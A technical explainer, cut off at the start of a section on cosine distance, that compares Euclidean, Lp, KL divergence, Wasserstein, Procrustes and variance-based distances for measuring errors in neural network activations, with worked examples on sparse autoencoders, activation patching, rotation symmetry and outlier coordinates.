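# Distance functions for comparing neural network activations: Euclidean, Lp, KL divergence and Wasserstein

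## What is being compared, and what a distance has to do

A distance function takes two objects and returns a number that is small when they are alike and large when they differ. In interpretability research, the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs, the objects are usually activations, the numbers a network computes between input and output. Researchers often replace some activations with an approximation or an edited version, and then need to know how far the result is from the original. The usual candidates are Euclidean distance, the wider family of Lp distances that includes it, Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and Wasserstein distance. These can rank two approximations differently, and much of the difference arises because they apply to different kinds of objects.

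### From activations to probabilities

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network holds a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each token, and each layer computes a new version of it, called an activation. The architecture fixes the length of these vectors. Gaperon, the model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 coordinates. Recording one layer of such a model on 8 passages of 128 tokens each gives 8 × 128 × 4,096 numbers, about 4.2 million. These numbers form a three-dimensional array, or tensor, whose axes are passages, token positions and coordinates. Stacking the passages gives a table with 1,024 rows, one activation per row.

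Almost all current language models are transformers, and the standard way of describing the activations of a transformer comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At each token position there is a residual stream, a running vector to which every layer adds its output. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write the step at layer ℓ as

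$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

The attention term brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward term depends only on the vector at its own position. Because each layer only adds to the sum, an error introduced at layer 10 stays in it unless a later layer cancels it.

After the last layer the network normalises the final vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives one raw score per token, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits $z$ into probabilities for the next token:

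$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

With a vocabulary of three tokens, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Logits of 7, 6 and 5 are 8.7 away in Euclidean distance but give exactly the same probabilities. This is because, as *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) points out, adding a constant to every logit has no effect on the output.

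### Pairs, predictions and clouds

Suppose a researcher has an activation and a proposed replacement for it, at the same layer and for the same token. Each coordinate of one corresponds to the same coordinate of the other, so it makes sense to subtract them and measure the length of the difference. Lp distances suit this kind of paired comparison. Euclidean distance, the ordinary straight-line distance, is the case p = 2.

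Unlike an activation vector, a next-token distribution is a list of non-negative numbers that sum to one, with one entry for each token in the vocabulary. KL divergence can compare two such distributions over the same vocabulary. It is the average, under one distribution, of the log ratio of its probabilities to those of the other. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), distinguishes representational measures, which compare activations, from functional measures, which compare outputs. Outputs are easier to compare because each entry has a fixed meaning. The entry for "Rome" is the probability of the same token in any model with that vocabulary.

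The objects being compared can also be clouds, which are sets of activations treated as points. A researcher may have a thousand activations from ordinary text and a thousand from runs with some intervention on different prompts, with no pairing between the two sets. *HOLE* (Athreya and Rosen, 2025) collects a cloud of this kind using hooks, small functions that copy a layer's output while the network runs. Its 200 test images give 200 points in a space with one dimension per unit in the layer. Two clouds can be compared using Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that points must move to turn one cloud into the other.

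Confusing pairs with clouds can hide errors. Suppose a network produces the one-coordinate activations 0 and 10 on two inputs, and a faulty replacement produces 10 and 0. Each activation is off by 10 when paired with its original, but the two sets are identical as clouds, so the Wasserstein distance between them is zero.

Comparing intermediate activations by the KL divergence between next-token distributions requires first mapping each activation to such a distribution. One way is to run the rest of the network. A lens, which decodes an intermediate activation directly into next-token probabilities, takes less computation. The simplest, the logit lens, skips the remaining layers and applies the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix. Other lenses first apply a learned correction. The choice of map makes a large difference. In two models of 32 billion parameters, Lombardo and colleagues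 found that a learned lens already ranked the network's eventual top token first at about 20% of positions after layer 1, while the logit lens recovered almost nothing until the last stretch of layers. An intermediate activation therefore has no next-token distribution of its own, and a KL divergence computed for it depends partly on the lens.

Wasserstein distance extends easily from single points to clouds of points, but KL divergence does not. A single activation can be treated as a cloud with all its mass at one point. Duong, Zhou and colleagues (2022) note in *Representational Dissimilarity Metric Spaces for Stochastic Neural Networks* that the Wasserstein distance between two such clouds is exactly the Euclidean distance between the points. The KL divergence between them is infinite whenever the points differ, however close they are. Computing a KL divergence between clouds of activations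 therefore requires first fitting a smooth probability density, such as a Gaussian, to each cloud, and the result depends on how good the fit is.

Agreement in one comparison also does not guarantee agreement in the others. If two runs of one network have identical activations at every position of some layer, everything after that layer is identical too. But Klabunde and colleagues stress that similar outputs can come from dissimilar activations, and that similar-looking activations can still yield different outputs.

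### Metrics and divergences

A distance $d$ is a metric if it is never negative, is zero exactly when the two objects are identical, is symmetric ($d(a,b) = d(b,a)$), and obeys the triangle inequality ($d(a,c) \le d(a,b) + d(b,c)$). The triangle inequality means that going through a third point is never shorter than going directly. Lp distances with $p \ge 1$ are metrics, and so is Wasserstein distance when the underlying distance between points is a metric.

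A divergence only has to be non-negative, and zero exactly when the two distributions are the same. KL divergence is the standard example. For a fair coin P and a coin Q that lands heads nine times in ten, KL(P‖Q) is 0.51 and KL(Q‖P) is 0.37 (in natural logarithms), so a KL figure is incomplete without its direction.

Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, explain why a distance needs symmetry and the triangle inequality. If we measure similarity by how well a linear regression predicts network A's activations from network B's, swapping A and B changes the result. Without the triangle inequality, two networks can both be close to a third but far from each other, which undermines attempts to cluster networks.

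Symmetry matters little when comparing one original with one replacement, because it is clear which is which. The triangle inequality matters when one approximation is itself approximated. If a first approximation is within 2 of the original in Euclidean distance, and a second is within 3 of the first, then the second is within 5 of the original. KL divergence gives no such guarantee, and neither does squared Euclidean distance, on which mean squared error is based. For the points 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the squared distance is 1 from 0 to 1 and 1 from 1 to 2, but 4 from 0 to 2, more than the other two combined.

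### Invariance

A distance is invariant to a transformation if applying the transformation to both objects leaves the distance unchanged. For example, the activations (1, 2) and (4, 6) differ by 3 and 4, so the Euclidean distance between them is 5. Rotating the plane by 45 degrees or adding 10 to every coordinate of both leaves the distance at 5, but changing units so that every coordinate is multiplied by 100 makes it 500. Making the distance invariant to units as well requires dividing by a length in the same units, such as the spread of the data. Mahalanobis distance does this separately for each direction in which the data vary, and it is invariant to all three transformations if the spread is recomputed from the transformed data each time.

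Some Lp distances lack even the first of these invariances. The L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences between coordinates, is 7 for the two points above but about 5.7 after the 45-degree rotation, because it depends on the direction of the coordinate axes.

A measure can be invariant to too much. Many measures for comparing activations are invariant to reordering the coordinates, because the order of a network's units is arbitrary. Klabunde and colleagues warn that applying such a measure to outputs makes a classifier that is certain of one class equivalent to one that is certain of another.

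### Replace, run, compare

Most experiments that call for these distances use activation patching, in which a researcher replaces activations in one run of a network with values from elsewhere. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher saves the activations from the Louvre prompt, then runs the Colosseum prompt and overwrites its activations at a chosen layer with the saved ones. If the logits for "Rome" and "Paris" shift towards "Paris", the activations at that layer carried information about the landmark. The prompts share their language and grammar and both ask for a location, so the patch does not disturb how the network processes those features. Other experiments insert zeros (zero ablation) or the average activation over a dataset (mean ablation). Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly more principled,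 because zero has no special meaning for an activation.

The replacement can also be an approximation. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rebuilds an activation $x$ from a few active features out of a long list. An encoder computes the strength of each feature, and a decoder adds up the features' directions in proportion:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b) + c), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b$$

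ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and $b$ and $c$ are learned offsets. Training minimises the squared error between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ plus a penalty on the sum of the feature strengths, and the penalty pushes most of them to zero. The list of feature strengths is much longer than the activation. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) trains SAEs with 8 and 32 times as many features as coordinates, or 512 and 2,048 features for the 64-coordinate residual stream of its smallest network.

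An SAE is faithful if it preserves what the network does. To test this, a researcher replaces $x$ with $\hat{x}$, runs the remaining layers, and compares the output with that of the original run. The same experiment allows all three comparisons. The researcher can measure the Lp distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$, the KL divergence between the two output distributions, or, after collecting many reconstructed activations, the Wasserstein distance between their distribution and that of natural activations, which the network produces on ordinary inputs without intervention.

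Comparing outputs also requires choosing a measure. The logit difference, the gap between the logits of two chosen answers, tracks performance on one task, and Heimersheim and Nanda trust it most when several measures disagree. KL divergence covers the whole output distribution, so it detects any change, including improvements on the task and changes that nobody cares about.

### When the coordinates do not match

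In all these experiments, the original and the replacement are in the same network, so their coordinates already match. Every Lp distance depends on this match. The coordinates of two different networks don't match, and the mismatch can be complete even when the networks compute the same function.

Rotating a network's intermediate activations can leave its outputs unchanged. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) consider a network that multiplies its input by a matrix $W_1$ and then by $W_2$. Inserting a rotation $O$ after the first matrix and its inverse before the second rotates every intermediate activation, but the output $x W_1 O O^{-1} W_2$ stays the same. Elhage and colleagues observed that the residual stream of a transformer can be rotated in the same way. *ARO* (2026) gives the exact condition for transformers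 with RMSNorm, a normalisation that only rescales a vector: the same rotation must be applied to every matrix that takes input from the residual stream or adds to it, from the embedding to the output head. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) proves that the rotated copy gives identical outputs on every input. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which singles out one direction and breaks the symmetry, but *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to restore it by absorbing the subtraction into the neighbouring matrices. The KL divergence between the outputs of a network and its rotated copy is therefore zero on every input, while the Euclidean distance between their activations can be as much as twice the activations' length, as it is when every coordinate changes sign.

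There is some evidence that separately trained networks differ by roughly a rotation. McCann compared copies of Pythia-70m, a language model with 70 million parameters, trained from nine random starting points. An SAE trained on one copy reconstructed another copy's activations worse than a constant guess of the mean. After a single rotation, fitted on one batch of activations, it did nearly as well as on its own network. The usual check for shared features, the angle between decoder directions, had not revealed the problem, since 98% of the features had a close enough partner in the other copy's SAE. This is odd, because rotating the activations should rotate the decoder directions too. The paper is also a single-author preprint on small models, so it is better treated as an illustration than as a settled fact about large ones. The axes in trained networks are also not wholly arbitrary.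 Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that individual coordinates have special significance in practice, and provisionally attributes this to the Adam optimiser, which scales its updates coordinate by coordinate.

Either way, Duong and colleagues call the raw Euclidean distance between two networks' activations "nearly always useless". The remedy is to align first. Run both networks on the same inputs, put the activations in tables $X$ and $Y$ with one row per input, subtract the column means, and search for the rotation or reflection $Q$ that brings them closest:

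$$d(X, Y) = \min_Q \lVert X - YQ \rVert$$

This is the Procrustes distance. It is a metric if we count rotated copies as identical, and Williams and colleagues note that the best $Q$ has a closed-form solution. If one network has fewer coordinates than the other, *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (2023) suggests padding the smaller network's table with columns of zeros. The distance still depends on overall scale, as *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* (2023) points out, so a copy of a network with activations twice as large counts as different.

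Klabunde and colleagues describe a dispute over whether a distance should ignore all invertible linear maps, not only rotations. Raghu and colleagues argued that it should, because the next linear layer could undo such a map. Kornblith and colleagues replied that such maps affect training, and that the comparison becomes uninformative when there are more coordinates than inputs. For example, with 1,000 inputs and 4,096 coordinates, an invertible linear map can turn any full-rank table of activations into any other, so the distance is zero whatever the two networks compute.

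## Euclidean distance and the Lp family

Take an activation $x$, a replacement $\hat{x}$, and the error $e = \hat{x} - x$, which has one entry for each of the $d$ coordinates. Every Lp distance turns those entries into a single number by the same formula:

$$\lVert e \rVert_p = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{d} |e_i|^p\right)^{1/p}$$

L1, or Manhattan distance, is the sum of the absolute errors. L2 is Euclidean distance. As p grows, the largest absolute error makes up more of the sum, and the distance approaches L∞, which is the largest absolute error in any coordinate. For the error (3, −4), the L∞ distance is 4.

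The formula also works for p between 0 and 1, but then the triangle inequality fails. With p = 0.5, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have length 1, while their sum (1, 1) has length (1 + 1)² = 4. Mathematicians call such a length a quasinorm.

Raising p never increases the distance, and there is a limit to how much it can reduce it. For p < q,

$$\lVert e \rVert_q \;\le\; \lVert e \rVert_p \;\le\; d^{\,1/p - 1/q}\, \lVert e \rVert_q$$

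To prove the left half, we can rescale $e$ so that its Lp length is 1. Every entry is then at most 1 in size, so its qth power is no larger than its pth power, and the qth powers sum to at most 1. The two lengths are equal when only one coordinate has any error. The right half becomes an equality when the error is the same size in every coordinate. L1 can exceed L2 by at most 41% in two dimensions, so the choice hardly matters there, but it can be 64 times as large in 4,096 dimensions.

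### Equal length, different errors

Here are four errors in 4,096 dimensions, all with a Euclidean length of 6.4. The values for Gaussian noise are typical ones.

| Error | L1 | L2 | L4 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 in every coordinate | 409.6 | 6.4 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.1 | 327 | 6.4 | 1.05 | 0.38 |
| 0.8 in 64 coordinates | 51.2 | 6.4 | 2.26 | 0.8 |
| 6.4 in one coordinate | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |

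The single large error is 1/64 the size of the even one under L1, 64 times its size under L∞, and the same size under L2. A researcher comparing two approximations with these errors could therefore prefer either one, or rate them equal, depending on the choice of p.

A small L∞ distance guarantees that no coordinate is far off, but every coordinate could still have a small error. Thousands of small errors add up to a large L1 distance, but a modest L1 distance can still include one badly wrong coordinate. L2 lies between the two and is the same for all four errors. Reporting L1 alongside L2 helps, because (L1/L2)² estimates how many coordinates share the error. It is 4,096 for the first row, 64 for the third and 1 for the last.

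### Rotation and the meaning of coordinates

Euclidean distance is the only member of the family that survives every rotation. If $O$ is a rotation matrix, then $O^\top O$ is the identity, so

$$\lVert Oe \rVert_2^2 = e^\top O^\top O e = e^\top e = \lVert e \rVert_2^2$$

For any other p, the only linear maps that preserve every length are those that reorder the coordinates or flip their signs.

The first and last rows of the table show how much this can matter, because a rotation can turn one into the other. In 4,096 dimensions, one such rotation is a Hadamard matrix whose entries are all 1/64 or −1/64. It turns an error of 6.4 in one coordinate into an error of 0.1 or −0.1 in every coordinate. Applying it to the residual stream of a transformer with RMSNorm, and adjusting the weights to match, leaves the outputs unchanged but increases the L1 size of the error from 6.4 to 409.6. An L1 or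 L∞ distance is therefore informative only if the individual coordinates mean something.

Comparing activations coordinate by coordinate is easiest to justify just after a nonlinearity such as ReLU, which acts on each coordinate separately. ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns (1, −1). The results differ, so the network's function depends on these particular axes, which interpretability researchers call a privileged basis. This makes it natural to measure error separately for each unit, or neuron. But *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) points out that neurons often respond to several unrelated features, so an L∞ distance identifies the neuron with the largest error without showing which feature went wrong.

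SAE features come closer to having one meaning each. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) used an SAE to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. The L1 distance between two lists of feature strengths is the total absolute change across features, and L∞ is the largest absolute change in any one feature. Both depend on how the features are scaled. Doubling the length of a feature's decoder direction and halving the feature's strength leaves the reconstruction unchanged but halves the measured change in that feature. The distances are therefore meaningful only if all the decoder directions have a fixed length.

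The residual stream is the doubtful case, since some of its coordinates may be special only because of the Adam optimiser. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* ruled out layer normalisation and finite-precision arithmetic as causes. A follow-up, *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, reproduced the effect in a 12-million-parameter model trained on short stories. The special coordinates did not appear when plain stochastic gradient descent replaced Adam, which is good evidence that Adam causes them, at least in a small model. This also weakens the case for L1 and L∞ here, because an axis can stand out as a by-product of training without representing a concept. Image models may be different. A blog post, *Residual Streams*, observes that their blocks apply ReLU immediately before adding to the stream, which privileges the coordinates.

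### Squared error as a training loss

SAEs and most other models that approximate activations are trained to minimise squared Euclidean distance, usually divided by the number of coordinates to give the mean squared error (MSE). All four errors in the table have an MSE of 6.4² / 4,096 = 0.01.

Squared error is appealing partly because it is convenient. It is a sum over coordinates, and its slope with respect to the i-th coordinate of the reconstruction is $2e_i$, where $e_i$ is the error in that coordinate. This slope shrinks smoothly to zero as the error does. The slope of L1 stays the same size however small the error is, and L∞ usually has a nonzero slope in only one coordinate at a time. Squared error is also rotation-invariant, which suits the residual stream, although an optimiser such as Adam makes training depend on the choice of axes again.

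There is a statistical justification too. Suppose the true activation equals the reconstruction plus independent Gaussian noise, with the same standard deviation σ in every coordinate. The negative log-probability of the activation is then

$$-\log p(x \mid \hat{x}) = \frac{\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{d}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2)$$

With σ fixed, the second term is constant, so the reconstruction with the smallest squared error also makes the data most probable. Similarly, minimizing L1 error makes the data most probable under Laplace noise, whose density falls off as $e^{-|e_i|/b}$ with fixed scale $b$. Laplace noise has heavier tails than Gaussian noise, so occasional large errors are more probable under it. The Gaussian model is a strong assumption for activations, because it penalizes an error of 0.1 equally in a coordinate that barely varies and in one that varies a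 hundred times as much.

Squaring also weights large errors heavily. An error of 6.4 in one coordinate adds as much to the loss as errors of 0.1 in 4,096 coordinates, and the slope of the loss with respect to that error is 64 times the slope for an error of 0.1. For the values 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, the single number that minimises squared error is the mean, 2, while the median, 0, minimises absolute error. *Fractional norms and quasinorms do not help to overcome the curse of dimensionality* (Mirkes, Allohibi and Gorban, 2020) notes that distances which grow more slowly than the square reduce the effect of outliers for this reason.

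The same thing happens across tokens. Suppose 999 reconstructions have a squared error of 1 and one has a squared error of 1,000. That one token then accounts for about half the total loss. The mean squared error is about 2, and its square root is 1.41, but the average Euclidean distance is only 1.03. Both are reasonable summaries of L2 error, so a paper that reports one should state whether it averaged the distances or their squares.

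The penalty on feature strengths in an SAE's training loss is an L1 length, and its kink at zero makes the features sparse. In the simplest case, with a single feature of ideal strength $a$, training minimises $(f - a)^2 + \lambda f$ over non-negative $f$. The solution is $a - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 0.4$, an ideal strength of 1 becomes 0.8, and anything below 0.2 becomes zero. A squared penalty, $\lambda f^2$, would give $a/(1+\lambda)$, which for positive $a$ is smaller than $a$ but never zero. The L1 penalty also makes the surviving features too weak, which adds Euclidean error.

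### Why random activations are all about equally far apart

An error of 6.4 is hard to judge without knowing how far apart unrelated activations are. Suppose the coordinates are independent and Gaussian with standard deviation s. The difference between two activations then has variance 2s² in each coordinate, so their squared distance in d dimensions averages 2ds². In 4,096 dimensions, the distance is about √8,192 × s, or 90.5s.

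The squared distance has a standard deviation of 2s²√(2d), about 181s². A small change in the squared distance, divided by twice the distance, gives the approximate change in the distance. Twice the distance is about 181s, so the standard deviation of the distance is about s, whatever the dimension. At 4,096 dimensions, this is 1.1% of the average distance, 90.5s. Among a million random pairs, hardly any would be closer than 85s or farther than 96s. This narrow spread is called concentration of distances. *High-Dimensional p-Norms* (2013) describes the points as seeming to lie on a sphere. Here the sphere's radius is 64s. The average distance is √2 times the radius, so the lines from the centre to any two points meet at nearly a right angle.

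Database researchers found this troubling because they search for similar items by finding the nearest neighbour. Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999) proved a more general result in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*. If the spread of the distances becomes negligible relative to their average as the dimension grows, the farthest point ends up hardly farther away than the nearest. In simulations with a million uniformly distributed points, the farthest was about ten million times as far away as the nearest in one dimension, but only four times as far in 20 dimensions.

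Concentration does less harm to the paired comparisons that are common in interpretability. Beyer and colleagues make an exception for queries that nearly match some data point, and a reconstruction is such a query. With s = 1, an error of 6.4 is far smaller than the distance of 90.5 between unrelated activations. But concentration also makes it far too easy for a reconstruction to be closer to its own original than to any other activation. A replacement that keeps only a tenth of an activation's deviation from the mean lies 57.6s from its original and about 64.3s from any other activation, with a spread of about 0.7s, so its nearest neighbour is almost certainly its original. Passing this test is therefore weak evidence of a good reconstruction.

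Methods that rely on distances between many activations are more vulnerable to distances becoming nearly uniform in high dimensions. Athreya and Rosen link activations that lie within a threshold of each other and follow the clusters as the threshold rises. On purely random points in thousands of dimensions, nearly all links would appear within a narrow range of thresholds. But activations from different image classes can form separate clusters, and the gap between clusters then remains visible even when distances within each cluster are almost uniform.

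### Does a smaller p help?

Aggarwal, Hinneburg and Keim (2001), in *On the Surprising Behavior of Distance Metrics in High Dimensional Space*, argued that the remedy was a smaller p. They measured relative contrast, the gap between the farthest and nearest distances divided by the nearest. For two points uniformly distributed in a cube, with distances measured from a corner, they showed that in high dimensions the expected contrast approaches

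$$\frac{C}{\sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{2p+1}}$$

where C is a constant. Every p loses contrast at the same rate, 1/√d, but a smaller p starts from a higher level. They also tested nearest neighbours on five real data sets. On one of them, Musk, the number of neighbours with the correct class label was 998 for L0.1, 683 for L1, 405 for L2 and 163 for L∞, against 140 for random choice. Aggarwal and colleagues explain the poor showing of L∞ by its dependence on the one coordinate in which two points differ most, which in high dimensions is often a noisy one.

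By their own formula, lowering p increases the contrast only modestly. Moving from L2 to L1 multiplies it by √(5/3), about 1.29. Moving from L2 toward p = 0 multiplies it by at most √5, about 2.24, and a fivefold increase in dimension cancels that gain.

More contrast does not reliably give better answers either. Mirkes and colleagues compared eight values of p on 37 classification tasks with between 4 and 5,000 attributes, labelling each item by its 11 nearest neighbours. L0.01 had the greatest contrast but was among the worst classifiers. After correction for multiple comparisons, L0.5, L1 and L2 did not differ significantly under any of three ways of preparing the data. Uncorrected pairwise tests favoured L1 over L2 in seven of nine comparisons, so the early preference for L1 may be partly justified, but the advantage is small.

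Tyukin, Grechuk and colleagues (2025) settled much of the theory in *When fractional quasi p-norms concentrate*. They proved that for a broad class of distributions with independent coordinates, including the uniform and the Gaussian, lengths concentrate exponentially fast as the dimension grows, however small p is. For Gaussian coordinates in 4,096 dimensions, their formulas imply a relative spread of 1.74% as p approaches zero, 1.18% for L1, 1.10% for L2 and 1.28% for L4. So for Gaussian data, L2 concentrates the most, and the spread increases as p moves away from 2 in either direction. The rule that contrast always falls as p rises came from points in a cube and does not hold in general.

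Tyukin and colleagues show that a small enough p does prevent concentration if each coordinate has some probability of being exactly zero. The length then depends almost entirely on how many coordinates are non-zero, and that number varies from point to point. This exception may matter for SAEs, because their feature strengths are mostly exact zeros. A distance with a very small p would come close to counting the features that differ between two inputs. That count can be useful, but it ignores how much each feature changed. The effect is also fragile, since replacing the zeros with 0.001 in simulations brought concentration back.

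### How many dimensions count

These figures for 4,096 dimensions assume that the coordinates vary independently, but real data usually have fewer degrees of freedom than coordinates. When Beyer and colleagues generated points on a two-dimensional plane inside spaces of up to 100 dimensions, the contrast stayed at its two-dimensional level. Correlation alone was not enough to preserve the contrast in another simulation, where every coordinate was correlated with every other but added some variation of its own. Distances there concentrated almost as fast as with independent coordinates.

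The relevant quantity is therefore the intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which the data vary. It can be far smaller than the number of coordinates, but it is hard to estimate. Using two geometric methods, Mirkes and colleagues obtained estimates of 10 and 2 for a data set with 5,000 attributes, and 436 and 14 for one with 500.

For activations, measuring the concentration directly is easier. A researcher can draw random pairs of natural activations from one layer and divide the standard deviation of their distances by the average distance. If the activations varied equally and independently in k directions, and not at all in the others, this ratio would be about 1/√(2k). A ratio of 10% therefore corresponds to about 50 such directions, even in a layer with 4,096 coordinates. The average distance is also a baseline for judging whether an error of 6.4 is large.

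## Scale, outlier coordinates and rescaled distances

An error of 6.4 can be small at one layer and large at another, because the activations change size. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, measured residual-stream activations over 10 million tokens in six Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The average Euclidean length of the activations increased with depth.

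A running sum should behave this way. If every layer added a vector of the same length in an independent random direction, the activation's squared length would grow in proportion to the number of layers, so it would be about three times as long after 36 layers as after 4. An error of 6.4 is 10% of an activation of length 64, but only 3.3% of one of length 192. The percentage better reflects the error in the next layer's input, because RMSNorm first divides the activation by the root mean square of its coordinates.

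Raw Euclidean errors therefore cannot be compared across layers, since they may rise with depth only because the activations grow. The same problem affects training. When Lawson and colleagues trained a single SAE on all layers, they rejected mean squared error as the loss because it would favour the layers with the largest activations.

### Outlier coordinates and massive activations

Coordinates also contribute unequally to a vector's length. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, examined four language models whose activations have 768 coordinates: BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. In the final layer of XLNet, one coordinate averaged 180, while the others averaged −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. They called such coordinates rogue dimensions.

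Timkey and van Schijndel measured how much rogue dimensions affect comparisons by computing the cosine similarity between activations for 500,000 random pairs of tokens, then deleting one coordinate and computing the similarities again. In XLNet's final layer, the new values explained only 2.8% of the variance in the old ones. In Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, the figure was 99.8%. They reached similar conclusions with Euclidean distance. In the late layers of these transformer models, a distance computed over 768 coordinates can therefore depend almost entirely on one to five of them.

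Some outliers appear only on particular tokens. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that the largest entry in a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B was 2,622, while the median size was 0.2. At most four of about 40,000 entries were this extreme, and they always lay in the same two coordinates, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. Sun and colleagues call an entry massive if it exceeds 100 and is roughly 1,000 times the median or more. They also found ten outlier features in LLaMA2-7B, which are coordinates that are large on many tokens. None of these coordinates had massive activations.

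More recent models have massive activations too. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, traced them in Qwen3-4B to a single layer, where the first token's activation grows several hundredfold. The activation's length and direction then stay nearly constant through the middle layers, whatever the input. Qwen3-4B adds no special start token, so the effect occurs at whichever token comes first. They found a similar layer in models of other sizes and families.

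They also give a useful measure of how concentrated an activation is:

$$C = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \left(\frac{x_i^2}{\sum_j x_j^2}\right)^2$$

C is 1 if a single coordinate holds all the squared length and 1/d if all d coordinates hold equal shares, so 1/C estimates how many coordinates effectively determine a Euclidean length.

A single token with very large coordinates can dominate a squared error averaged over tokens. In LLaMA2-7B, Sun and colleagues measured averages of 2,557 and −1,507 for the two largest coordinates of the first token's activation, which therefore has a length of at least 2,968. An ordinary activation, with 4,096 coordinates and a standard deviation of about 0.35, has a length of about 22. A 1% error on the first token then adds about 880 to the total squared error, more than the roughly 500 added by replacing an ordinary activation with zeros.

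### Relative error and centring

The simplest correction for scale is relative error, which divides the error by the length of the original activation:

$$\frac{\lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert_2}{\lVert x \rVert_2}$$

Rotating all the activations or multiplying them by 100 leaves the relative error unchanged, and replacing an activation with zeros always gives 1. The drawback is that it measures length from zero. In the XLNet figures, the 767 coordinates other than the large one have a combined length of about 0.77 × √767, or 21. If the large coordinate were always exactly 180, replacing every activation with the average activation would give a relative error of only about 12%, even though the replacement contains no information about the input.

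Centring fixes this by subtracting the average activation μ from both $x$ and $\hat{x}$. The Euclidean distance between them stays the same because μ cancels, but the denominator of the relative error becomes $\lVert x - \mu \rVert_2$. In the XLNet example, the error of the constant replacement rises from 12% to 100%. However, the score then depends on the dataset used to compute μ. The denominator is also tiny for activations near μ, so a few of them can dominate an average of relative errors.

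### Fraction of variance unexplained

Summing over tokens before dividing avoids the tiny denominators. The result is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which Lawson and colleagues used as their training loss:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\sum_t \lVert x_t - \hat{x}_t \rVert_2^2}{\sum_t \lVert x_t - \mu \rVert_2^2}$$

Here t runs over tokens. The FVU is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 if every reconstruction is just the mean. It can exceed 1, as it did when McCann applied an SAE to another copy of the network without first rotating the activations. Because the errors are squared, an FVU of 1% means the typical error is 10% of the typical distance from the mean.

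FVU corrects for overall scale, but not for differences in scale between coordinates. Suppose an activation has 100 uncorrelated coordinates, one with a variance of 10,000 and 99 with a variance of 1, for a total variance of 10,099. A reconstruction that gets the first coordinate exactly right and replaces the other 99 with their means has an FVU of 99/10,099, or about 1%, which is an excellent score for a reconstruction that has lost 99 of the 100 coordinates. If it instead gets those 99 exactly right and replaces the first with its mean, its FVU is about 99%.

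Massive activations can produce much the same result in a real model. Suppose a researcher records LLaMA2-7B's activations on passages of 128 tokens and, for simplicity, only the first token of each passage has massive activations. The researcher then replaces each first token's activations with the average over first tokens, and every other token's activations with the average over the rest. The replacements contain no information about the text except where each passage begins. With the figures above, the squared error is about 710 per token and the total variance about 69,000, so the FVU is again about 1%. Excluding the first tokens raises the FVU to 100%. An FVU for a language model is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher states which tokens it covers.

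### Standardising each coordinate

Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardising, which subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation:

$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Every coordinate then has a variance of 1, so none can dominate the distance because of its units. In the example with 100 coordinates, the reconstruction that preserves only the first coordinate now leaves 99% of the variance unexplained and the one that loses only the first leaves 1%, so their ranking reverses.

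To test the correction, they compared the cosines between words with human similarity ratings from four datasets. Centring alone helped in most models, but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions vary too much for subtracting a mean to help. Standardising was the most successful method they tried, and it improved agreement everywhere except in BERT's early layers. Later layers had seemed to lose information about word meaning, but after standardising they matched human ratings about as well as the middle layers did, so the apparent loss was mostly an artefact of the distance. This is good evidence that standardising helps recover word meaning, though a distance can agree with human ratings without being faithful to the network.

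Standardised distances depend on the choice of axes. If we rotate the activations first, each new coordinate mixes several old ones and has a different standard deviation, so the distances change. Standardising also magnifies differences in coordinates that barely vary. If a coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.001, a difference of 0.01 becomes 10 after standardising, although it may be only rounding error. Standardising also doesn't account for correlations between coordinates, because it rescales each one separately.

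### Cosine distance

Cosine distance discards length altogether and compares only directions:

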